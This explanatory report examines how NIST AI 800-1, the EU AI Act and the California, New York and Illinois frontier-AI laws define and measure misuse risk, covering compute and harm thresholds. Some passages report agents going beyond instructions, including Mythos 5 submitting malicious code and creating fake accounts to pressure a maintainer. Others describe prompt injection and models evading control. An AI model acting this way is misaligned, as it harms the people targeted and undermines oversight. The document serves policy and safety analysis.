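# Misuse risk from dual-use foundation models: how regulators and standards bodies define it and how it is measured

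## What misuse risk is and who defines it

Misuse risk is the risk that someone will deliberately use an artificial intelligence (AI) model to cause harm. People use the term mostly for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A developer trains such a model once on very broad data, and other people then use it for thousands of different tasks. A model that explains a virology paper to a student may also help someone who wants a biological weapon, and a model that finds security holes for a software company can also find them for a thief. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies now try to judge how much danger that help adds, but they do not all define misuse risk the same way.

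"Dual-use" is an older word from export control, where it marks goods with both civilian and military applications. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that writes measurement standards, uses it more loosely. In July 2024 NIST explained that people sometimes call foundation models dual-use "because of their potential for both benefit and harm", which is true of most useful things. The official US definition is narrower. It comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, and it covers a model that

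- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data from other parts, without human labels);
- has at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and works across a wide range of contexts;
- performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

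The order gives three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for non-experts; enabling powerful offensive cyber operations; and evading human control through deception. In its glossary entry for *dual-use foundation model*, NIST adds that a model still counts if its developer ships it with safeguards against dangerous use. The definition therefore depends on what the model could do, even if the public version refuses dangerous requests.

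### The glossary definition

The US government's definition of misuse risk is in the glossary of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), draft guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST. The entry begins, "A risk that an AI model will be deliberately misused to cause harm."

That sentence uses the word "misused" to define misuse, but it does set two conditions, intent and harm. The intent condition excludes accidents and AI agents that go astray on their own. NIST and two security agencies published separate federal guidance on such agents in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies limited the guidance to "uninstructed" actions and treated anything an attacker had induced the agent to do as instructed. It remains unclear where use ends and misuse begins. A security tester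 and a criminal may type the same request into the same model. They differ in permission and purpose, which testing the model can't reveal.

The usable part of the entry is its second sentence, which the institute took from NIST's general AI Risk Management Framework. There, risk is a "composite measure of the probability that a harm occurs and the magnitude" of that harm. The simplest composite is a product:

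misuse risk = probability of harm × magnitude of harm

Suppose one model creates a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another creates a one-in-two yearly chance of a hospital cyberattack that kills 20. Multiplying probability by magnitude gives 10 expected deaths a year in both hypothetical cases. The term "composite measure" does not require multiplication, and the institute invites qualitative estimates as well as numbers, so a grid of low, medium and high would also satisfy the wording. Either way, an assessor has to estimate both probability and magnitude. The first draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), had only the circular sentence in its glossary.

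### Why the model is only part of the risk

"Misuse risks are not a function of the model alone," the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote. The same model can pose different risks when other circumstances change.

The probability of harm depends on how many people want to cause it, how skilled they are and what they can afford. A criminal gang and a state would use automated discovery of software vulnerabilities differently, so the institute treats them as separate threats even though the capability is the same. Someone who can already get the same help from a textbook, a search engine or another model gains little from the model being assessed. Society's defences also matter, perhaps most of all. An attack usually needs equipment, materials and a means of delivery, and the institute thought that controls on physical materials may do far more to determine real-world risk. It also asked developers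 to revise their estimates when the wider world becomes more or less vulnerable, since this can change the risk from a model even if the model stays the same.

This is where uplift and marginal risk come in. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it. Marginal risk is the risk the model adds to what existing tools and information already make possible:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk without it

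Uplift is the improvement a model makes to a person's performance on a task, so an experimenter can measure it by giving the model to one group and withholding it from another. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds in the world as a whole, and it can't be measured this way because no one can observe the same world with and without the model. The two can also differ in size. If a model triples a novice's score on written planning questions, but carrying out the plan takes a laboratory the novice will never have, the uplift is large but the marginal risk may be close to zero. A slight uplift spread over a very large number of ill-intentioned users could still create a large marginal risk.

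The institute relied much more heavily on marginal risk in its second draft, and NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* listed this among the main changes. The draft's glossary has no entry for marginal risk or uplift. The argument for using marginal risk is that an assessor would otherwise blame a chatbot for information that any library offers. The worry is that the baseline (the tools and information the comparison assumes a person has without the model) keeps changing. Because the institute includes existing AI models in the baseline, a series of developers could each release a model slightly more capable than the last and truthfully report a low marginal risk while the total risk climbs.

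### From Executive Order 14110 to CAISSI

Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2024) described a last-minute release at the end of July 2024. More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society commented on the first draft of AI 800-1. The second draft followed on 15 January 2025, with new appendices on measurement methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

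Five days later, President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which the institute had cited as the source of its central definition. The institute had also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, and a national security memorandum of October 2024. NIST continued the consultation, updating its announcement in February and keeping the closing date of 15 March 2025.

There appears to be no public record that NIST has finalized or withdrawn AI 800-1 since comments on the second public draft closed. Digital Policy Alert's tracker page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, lists the close of comments as the latest event. In March 2026, a year later, NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page still offered that draft and asked for comments by the expired deadline. That same month, NIST (2026) presented its AI work to an advisory committee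 and listed AI 800-2 on automated evaluations, AI 800-3 on statistical models and AI 800-4 on monitoring after release, but not AI 800-1. NIST has probably just let the document lapse, but anyone who cites it is citing a draft with uncertain standing. However, NIST also included the definition of a dual-use foundation model in a finished guide to secure software development, and its online glossary still carried the full definition in May 2026.

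In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described as a pivot away from "safety". NIST also removed "safety" from the name of the associated consortium of outside organisations in May 2026, though MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* lists one on chemical and biological security among the consortium's six remaining task groups.

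Misuse testing continued under the new name. In its March 2026 presentation, NIST said that CAISI assesses models for dual-use capabilities in cyber, chemical and biological domains. It also said that CAISI chairs a task force that includes the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. CAISI then extended its pre-release testing to Google, Microsoft and xAI under agreements made in May 2026. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) linked the administration's change of attitude to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to establish the centre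 in law.

The next renaming had nothing to do with safety. Trump took to calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, and according to ExecutiveGov an executive order then told agencies to do the same in official communications. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. (In federal documents from this period "super intelligence" just means AI, not a system that outperforms humans.)

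The centre's condition matters more to an assessor than its name. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that the centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The story's headline claim, that officials there now report informally to the White House, is based on two unnamed former officials. The halt in publication seems the more serious problem for anyone checking a company's assessment, because they lose an independent set of results to compare it with.

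No obvious replacement for AI 800-1 is on the way either. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may add a section on AI misuse to its incident-response guide, but that would help organisations respond to harm, not estimate the risk beforehand.

### What AI 800-1 asks developers to do

The second draft is still a detailed official account of how an assessment should run. The U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote it mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and following it is voluntary. It has seven objectives:

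1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's abilities from similar models already in use, writes threat profiles (scenarios naming the actor, the malicious task, the way the model helps and how harm follows) and estimates likelihood and impact for each.
2. Plan to manage the risk, by matching each expected capability to safeguards and to the time and money they need.
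3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, where theft would add serious risk.
4. Measure the risk, by testing capabilities and by having red teams, people who play the attacker, try to defeat the safeguards.
5. Mitigate before deployment. If the remaining risk is too high, the developer changes or delays the release.
6. Monitor for misuse after release and respond to it.
7. Disclose how the organisation manages misuse risk, including incidents.

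In the second objective of its July 2024 draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to define, for each threat profile, a level of risk they consider unacceptable. In January 2025 the institute replaced that practice with the mapping from capabilities to safeguards. The newer draft still mentions an organisation's "risk tolerances", but it no longer lists setting one for each threat as a practice, so a developer could follow every practice without stating how much risk is too much.

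The institute acknowledged that the methods are immature and listed seven difficulties, some of which arise before testing begins. Foundation models are general-purpose, so nobody can write down every way to misuse them. Adding data, computing power and parameters usually improves a model's performance, but it is hard to predict which dangerous abilities will appear. Many developers also lack access to the expertise needed to judge, for example, a weapons scenario, because that expertise is scarce and sometimes closely guarded.

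Misuse risk is also hard to test. Evaluators struggle to imitate real attackers, who may have more time, better facilities or rarer skills, and a fully realistic imitation could be dangerous or unethical. Test results may not carry over to the real world. An inexpensive benchmark can suggest a dangerous ability that more rigorous and realistic testing does not confirm. Even an accurate capability result captures only part of the risk, because causing harm usually takes a chain of tasks and the model may help with only a few. Safeguards are often brittle, and there are few techniques for checking whether they would work under real conditions.

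Some of these errors understate the risk and others overstate it. A red team with less time than a real attacker tends to understate it, as does relying on a safeguard that has held up only in the laboratory. A benchmark that is easy to run tends to overstate it, as does any score that ignores the steps the model cannot help with. An assessor therefore can't apply one standard correction, or assume that a method that looks cautious will not understate the risk.

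### The other documents and the order of work

AI 800-1 never had legal force, and legal obligations now come from other documents. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". Providers can voluntarily sign its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to help show that they comply. California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess "catastrophic risk". New York's RAISE Act places similar duties on large developers, and Illinois SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI. Companies also have their own frameworks, chiefly Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which specify the capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards.

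Several of these texts cover other risks besides misuse. European and Californian legislators, for instance, also included models that escape their developers' control, so a company's figure for "catastrophic risk" would not measure the same thing as an AI 800-1 estimate of misuse risk.

The order of work is much the same under all of them. The assessor first establishes whether the document covers the model, then which harms count and how large they must be. The assessor next sets the threat profile and the baseline, and only then tests the model alone and, where the stakes justify the expense, people working with and without it. The assessor uses the results to estimate expected harm, compares the estimate or the capability behind it with a threshold, and reports the outcome in enough detail for somebody else to check. The order matters because an assessor who picks the baseline after seeing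 the test results can make the same model look harmless or alarming.

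## Which models the rules cover

An assessor first has to determine whether a document applies to the model. The US definition of a dual-use foundation model identifies dangerous models by their capabilities. Most later laws instead use a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, which is much easier to apply but only loosely related to danger.

### The dual-use definition, element by element

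Nearly every large language model learns from "broad data" and "generally" by self-supervision, so these elements of the definition exclude very little. The word "generally" prevents a developer from escaping the definition by adding some human-labelled data.

The size test, "at least tens of billions of parameters", is the only number in the definition, and it is vague. A model with 70 billion parameters passes and one with 3 billion fails, but 12 billion is debatable. Many models also pass it. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1* that developers had already released at least 180 models that were self-supervised and large enough. The five are researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, but wrote in their own names.

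The requirement that a model be "applicable across a wide range of contexts" excludes specialised systems. Applying it reduced the GovAI researchers' count to about 120 models, mostly based on their own judgement of which systems were specialised. They thought that few of these models, if any, posed a serious risk in 2024. The definition therefore relies almost entirely on its last element to separate risky models from the rest. That element covers a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks.

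The definition gives no measure for any of the important words in that element. "High" performance could mean better than a novice, as good as an expert or better than existing software. "Easily" is even harder to interpret. The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on new data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically takes under 1% of the computing used for the original training. If the original run cost $100 million, 1% is $1 million. A company would call that easy, but a lone attacker probably would not. The definition does not specify who is modifying the model, so the assessor has to choose.

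The clause on safeguards keeps a model in scope even if it refuses dangerous requests. It is less clear whether a model stays in scope when the developer removes the ability itself, for instance by filtering biological data out of the training set, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute lists as a way to mitigate misuse risk. On a natural reading, a filtered model falls outside the definition if it can't do the dangerous task, unless somebody could cheaply train the missing knowledge into it. An assessor who claims that filtering took a model out of scope would therefore need to test a fine-tuned version as well as the original.

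### Why a capability definition is circular

The definition is meant to identify the models whose developers should test for dangerous capabilities. But a developer can only tell whether a model performs well at dangerous tasks, or would after some modification, by testing it. A developer who has run no tests can truthfully say they don't know whether the guidelines apply. There is also a risk that a nervous developer will run the whole process on a harmless model, and the GovAI researchers worried about companies being overly cautious.

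AI 800-1 recommends that developers forecast a model's capabilities before training it, which is a partial solution. Forecasting works reasonably well for a model that resembles its predecessors, but badly for one that is suddenly much more capable, where coverage matters most. It also leaves the developer to judge whether a model is covered. That may be fine for voluntary guidance, but it is awkward in a law, where a regulator may need to prove that a company had a duty.

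Legislators have mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, because a company knows it before testing the model and somebody else could in principle check it. Larger training runs tend to produce more capable models, so compute gives some indication of ability. The GovAI researchers called it a "good, but imperfect" proxy. The institute was more cautious, describing compute, data and parameter counts as useful heuristics in some instances, with limited precision and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk.

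Compute thresholds are also attractive because they limit the burden of regulation. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so a compute threshold puts the burden on them and exempts everyone else.

### The compute and revenue tests

The EU AI Act sets the lower threshold. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the rule as a presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) poses systemic risk. The model's provider takes on extra duties but can try to show that the model is an exception.

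The European Commission can also designate a model below the line, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing used in training;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- benchmark results and other evidence of capability;
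- market reach, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end users.

The EU's fallback test is a little closer to a test of risk than its main test because it includes reach and user numbers, which bear on how many people could misuse a model rather than on the model's ability.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than that amount, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer. The statute defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and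 adaptable to many distinct tasks. It sets no minimum number of parameters and has no capability test.

New York's rule, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is now almost word for word the same. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and they take effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed the original act's requirement that computing costs exceed $100 million and its separate clause for copies of frontier models.

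The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same wording. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the same figures for the act as passed. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, that it also takes effect on 1 January 2027, and that it adds annual independent audits for the larger companies.

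| Document | Test for the model | Test for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 (voluntary draft) | Tens of billions of parameters, wide applicability, high performance at dangerous tasks | None |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties |
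| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same, with an exemption for academic research at New York colleges |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California |

The revenue test counts the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. In California, any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a short transparency report with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Only a "large frontier developer", with revenue above $500 million, must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could therefore train one of the most capable models in the world without having to publish what its risk assessments found. Revenue is presumably a proxy for the ability to pay for compliance, because it has no obvious connection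 to how dangerous a model is.

### Working out which side of the line a model is on

For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two (a multiplication and an addition) occur when the model makes its prediction, and about four more occur when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters.

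Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵

Training the model took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 3.6 times the EU threshold and about a third of the American one. The model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under EU law, but it is not a frontier model under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The developer would need to use another 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations on later training before the state laws applied. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on the same data would take 9 × 10²³ operations, far below both thresholds, although it may just pass the size test in the dual-use definition.

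Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters active for each token. If only 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, the total drops to 3.6 × 10²⁴ and the model falls below the EU threshold too. Reinforcement learning also complicates the count because a model may generate huge numbers of practice attempts that the developer then trains it on. California's definition includes reinforcement learning in the total but does not specify whether generating those attempts counts.

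Outsiders have an even harder time, because they often don't know the inputs. Companies do not necessarily disclose the exact figure or even track it, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* said that no existing model exceeded the 10²⁶ threshold and put it several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* counted a handful of models above it. The two pages can't be much more than a year apart, too short a time to explain a gap of a hundredfold or more. The law firm's account seems much more plausible, but the disagreement shows that even informed readers can differ on whether the threshold covers any existing model.

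### Where compute and danger come apart

Suppose a developer does know its total exactly. Would a low number mean a safe model? There are several reasons to doubt it.

Training methods keep improving, so reaching a given level of ability takes less and less computing. If, for example, the amount halved every year, an ability that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 6 × 10²⁵ next year, below the state thresholds, and would fall below the EU threshold in the fourth year. Meanwhile, the largest companies keep spending more. Crowell & Moring cites unnamed analysts who expect about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more models that are no longer at the frontier, and misses smaller ones that have gained the abilities legislators worried about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes a critic, Sara Hooker, who calls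 hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computing. The version of the bill that the New York State Senate first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* gives the minimum as $5 million in computing costs for the student. The amended definition has no such clause. A student trained from scratch is a new model, so the argument that distillation is a "material modification" of the teacher looks weak.

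Computing at the time of use can also make up for less computing in training. A user can have the model reason at length before answering, or generate many answers and keep the best. According to *Beyond Training*, none of the existing threshold regimes attaches a duty to this kind of computing. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two amounts:

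capability score = a × log(training compute) + b × log(compute at use)

With equal weights, using ten times as much compute to run a model would offset a tenfold cut in training compute. This measure is probably a better guide to ability, though the paper calls it imperfect. It has a serious drawback as a legal test, because training compute is fixed once training ends, while each user decides how much compute to use on a question. A regulator would have to assume some amount, and a state could use far more than a hobbyist. Compute at use seems more suitable for testing, where the assessor can set and report the amount, than for deciding who is covered.

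California's statute has a gap in how it covers fine-tuned models. One company could train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publish it, and a second could fine-tune it on dangerous material using a tiny fraction of that compute. The result is arguably still a frontier model, because California's counting rule includes the original run. But the statute defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the full 10²⁶ operations. The second company has not, so it has no duties. Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's amended act similarly, as excluding companies that only build applications on other developers' models.

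SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor to California's law, would have set a separate threshold for fine-tuned models. It would have covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. That threshold would still have missed most cases, because ordinary fine-tuning, at 1% of a 10²⁶-operation training run, takes 10²⁴ operations, about one-thirtieth of the bill's minimum. The phrase "could be easily modified" in the dual-use definition is vague, but it handles fine-tuning better because it makes the first developer consider what others could turn the model into.

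### Specialised biology models

The most awkward omission is models that are dangerous because they are specialised, such as biological design tools. These tools learn from data such as protein or DNA sequences and help scientists design new molecules. They may have few parameters and need little computing power. AI 800-1 expressly leaves them out. A footnote on scope gives "smaller, domain-specific models" as an example of a risk the document does not address, though it notes that people can misuse these models too.

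Lowering the compute threshold would not bring biological design tools under the state laws, which cover only models designed for generality. Executive Order 14110's reporting rules set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure. That threshold ended when the order was revoked. The GovAI researchers had urged NIST to say that some or all of its guidance might suit biological design tools even though they don't fit the definition. In its second draft, NIST said only that developers should manage such risks and may find relevant parts of the guidelines consistent with doing so.

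The institute warned that biological risk may come from how foundation models interact with new biotechnology tools, and it suggested testing models with the specialist software that a human scientist would use. An assessor can therefore include a narrow tool when testing a covered general model, which partly closes the gap in coverage. The rules still do not cover a narrow tool used on its own by someone who already knows how to use it.

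### Bright lines and deliberate ambiguity

The GovAI researchers advised NIST to keep the definition somewhat ambiguous, because nobody knows exactly which models pose serious risks, and to reduce the uncertainty with examples of models that would and would not be covered. Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would probably be covered, as would any model that exceeded preset thresholds for misuse-relevant abilities. Image-only models would not be covered because they aren't widely applicable. Developers of models below 10²⁶ operations could follow a simpler process than those above it, with fewer and less detailed threat profiles.

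This scheme covers any model with a high compute total, without excluding models with a low one. That avoids the worst error of the state laws, which impose no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, whatever it can do. The institute did not adopt the lists in the definition or scope section of its second draft. However, at least for chemical and biological misuse, it did vary the effort by reserving detailed threat profiles mainly for models that may increase malicious actors' capabilities. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, had also objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike, though it wanted the guidance to vary with features such as openness.

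The case for a clear threshold is strongest where developers can be penalized for mistakes. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one, which seems unfair to impose on a company that could not have known it was covered. California's SB 53 addresses this concern by requiring the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers predict whether they will be covered, but so far it is hard for outsiders to verify.

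Ambiguity suits AI 800-1, because a developer that guesses wrong does some unnecessary testing, but a statute with fines is better served by a numerical threshold. It would be a mistake to treat that threshold as a finding about danger, and California's legislators did not. They acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need another law. The annual review may not help with those models, because its stated aim is to keep the definition at the frontier, which points towards raising the threshold as training runs grow.

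## What counts as misuse and how much harm counts as catastrophic

A document may cover a model but not the harm an assessor is worried about. Documents differ on who must cause a harm for it to count, whether they must intend it, and how many people it must hurt or how much it must cost. For example, some cyberattacks that would have counted as a "critical harm" under the bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 fall outside the law he signed in 2025.

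### Deliberate misuse, carelessness and uninstructed agents

AI 800-1 covers deliberate misuse and leaves out accidents. The U.S. AI Safety Institute also separated unauthorised access, such as stealing a model's files, from unauthorised use, where someone with legitimate access, such as a paying customer, uses the model for a forbidden purpose.

The EU AI Act has a broader term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which doesn't require any intent to harm. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, it means using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. The provider states the intended purpose in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, which gives it some control over what counts as misuse. The term is much less useful for a model that answers more or less any question than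 for a medical triage tool, because the model's purpose is too broad to depart from.

The Act applies that term to AI systems, which are roughly finished products. Its extra duties for the most capable general-purpose models depend instead on "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) defines as a risk specific to those models' high-impact capabilities. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of products that use the model.

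The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk does not depend on intent. *Recital 110* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists "conditions of misuse" among the influences on systemic risk, alongside a model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools. Misuse is therefore only one of several causes a provider has to consider.

The October 2026 guidance on AI agents from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency uses "control incident" for an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator set, explicitly or implicitly. According to The Vanguard USA, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action. National Law Review explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the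 target in an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

A criminal who tells a model to find a way into a bank's network is plainly misusing it under AI 800-1. This is also foreseeable misuse under the EU wording, because providers don't intend their models for this use but know that some customers are criminals. It isn't a control incident, however much damage follows, because the model did what its operator told it to do.

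Suppose a hospital pharmacist asks a general chatbot to calculate doses, ignoring the provider's warning against medical use, and accidentally poisons several patients. AI 800-1 excludes this case because it is an accident. It isn't a control incident either, since the chatbot only answered the question. Only the EU's concept of foreseeable misuse covers it, and only because the provider warned against medical use.

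Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI (2026), reported that models acting as agents exceeded their instructions in July 2026, taking unsanctioned actions against real people outside its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed. Nobody had set out to harm the maintainer, so this was not misuse under AI 800-1. It fits the October definition of a control incident. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also wide enough to include it, because the recital mentions autonomy.

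Even here the boundary is not very clear. The evaluators were testing cyber skills, so they had presumably given the models some offensive task, and the models went beyond it. To call an action uninstructed, an investigator has to work out what the instruction covered, which is hard when the operator did not state its limits.

Prompt injection makes this harder. An attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The operator never asked for the result, yet the action counts as instructed under the October guidance. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga called this exclusion a blind spot. That seems right for a team trying to stop a misbehaving agent, since they have to shut it down whoever is to blame. The agencies' choice makes sense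 for someone estimating misuse risk, because injected attacks, unlike an agent's own errors, depend on how many attackers there are and what they want.

AI 800-1 also has a small gap here. An attacker who plants instructions has no account to abuse and has not broken into the model, so neither unauthorised use nor unauthorised access quite describes the attack. The glossary's phrase "deliberately misused" is broad enough to cover it, so an assessor should probably rely on that phrase.

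Some events involve both misuse and uninstructed action. A thief might use an agent to attack one company, and the agent might spread to forty others without being told to. None of that harm would have happened without the misuse, so it seems best to include the whole loss in the misuse estimate and record separately that the agent exceeded its instructions. According to MeriTalk, NIST may add a section on misuse to its incident-response guide that would also cover malfunction and other unintended actions. Combining them is sensible in an emergency, when responders may not know the cause, but an assessor would need to separate the causes before using the incident records to estimate misuse.

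### Where each text draws the line

A harm threshold is the amount of death, injury or damage at which a harm counts as catastrophic, critical or severe under a given document. The best-known threshold is in California's SB 53. According to the statute's text in AGORA, the harm must come from a single incident that either kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damaged or lost property. Deaths and serious injuries count equally, so serious injuries to 51 people would meet the threshold even if no one died.

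Legislators changed these terms before the bill passed. An earlier version, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, set the figure at more than 100 people and based the financial test on damage to "rights in money or property". The enacted wording, damage to or loss of property, includes intangible property, but it is unclear whether it covers lost sales or the cost of rebuilding computer systems, which can make up a large part of the losses from a cyberattack.

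SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor, used the term "critical harm". It set a financial threshold of $500 million for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and for certain crimes that a model committed with limited human oversight. It used the phrase "mass casualties" without specifying a number, and it also covered other grave harms of comparable severity.

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion in damages, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) reports that the governor signed the original act on 19 December 2025. The New York State Senate text shows that the amendments of March 2026 repealed the original article and added a new one. The current threshold is therefore the one quoted in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, which is more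 than fifty casualties, or more than $1 billion in damages, from a single incident.

The EU's test is a "significant impact" that can spread at scale, with no numerical threshold for harm. The recital's examples include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health. It also includes the spread of illegal content, which no American threshold in this group covers.

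Companies set different thresholds. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared company frameworks in July 2026 and used the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for deaths and injuries and at least 200 times California's for economic damage. The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's framework refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale" but gives no figure.

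AI 800-1 sets no harm threshold at all, and the institute left developers to define which misuse events to report.

### What SB 53 requires besides the numbers

A large enough harm is not automatically catastrophic under SB 53. The model must also have done one of three things in the incident:

- given expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
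- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

California's SB 53 requires the conduct and the harm to occur together, which some summaries obscure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualty and damage figures and each kind of conduct as separate items joined by "or", so expert help with a weapon would qualify even if it could never hurt more than a few people. The summary also gives the figures as 50 or more people and at least $1 billion, so it would count an incident that injured exactly 50 people, which the statute excludes.

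California's statute requires a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model will "materially contribute" to the harm. A contribution can be material without being the main cause. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) paraphrases this as a risk that "could cause" the harm, which suggests a stricter test than the statute sets. New York's earlier bill was stricter. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and very few catastrophes are a probable consequence of releasing a model.

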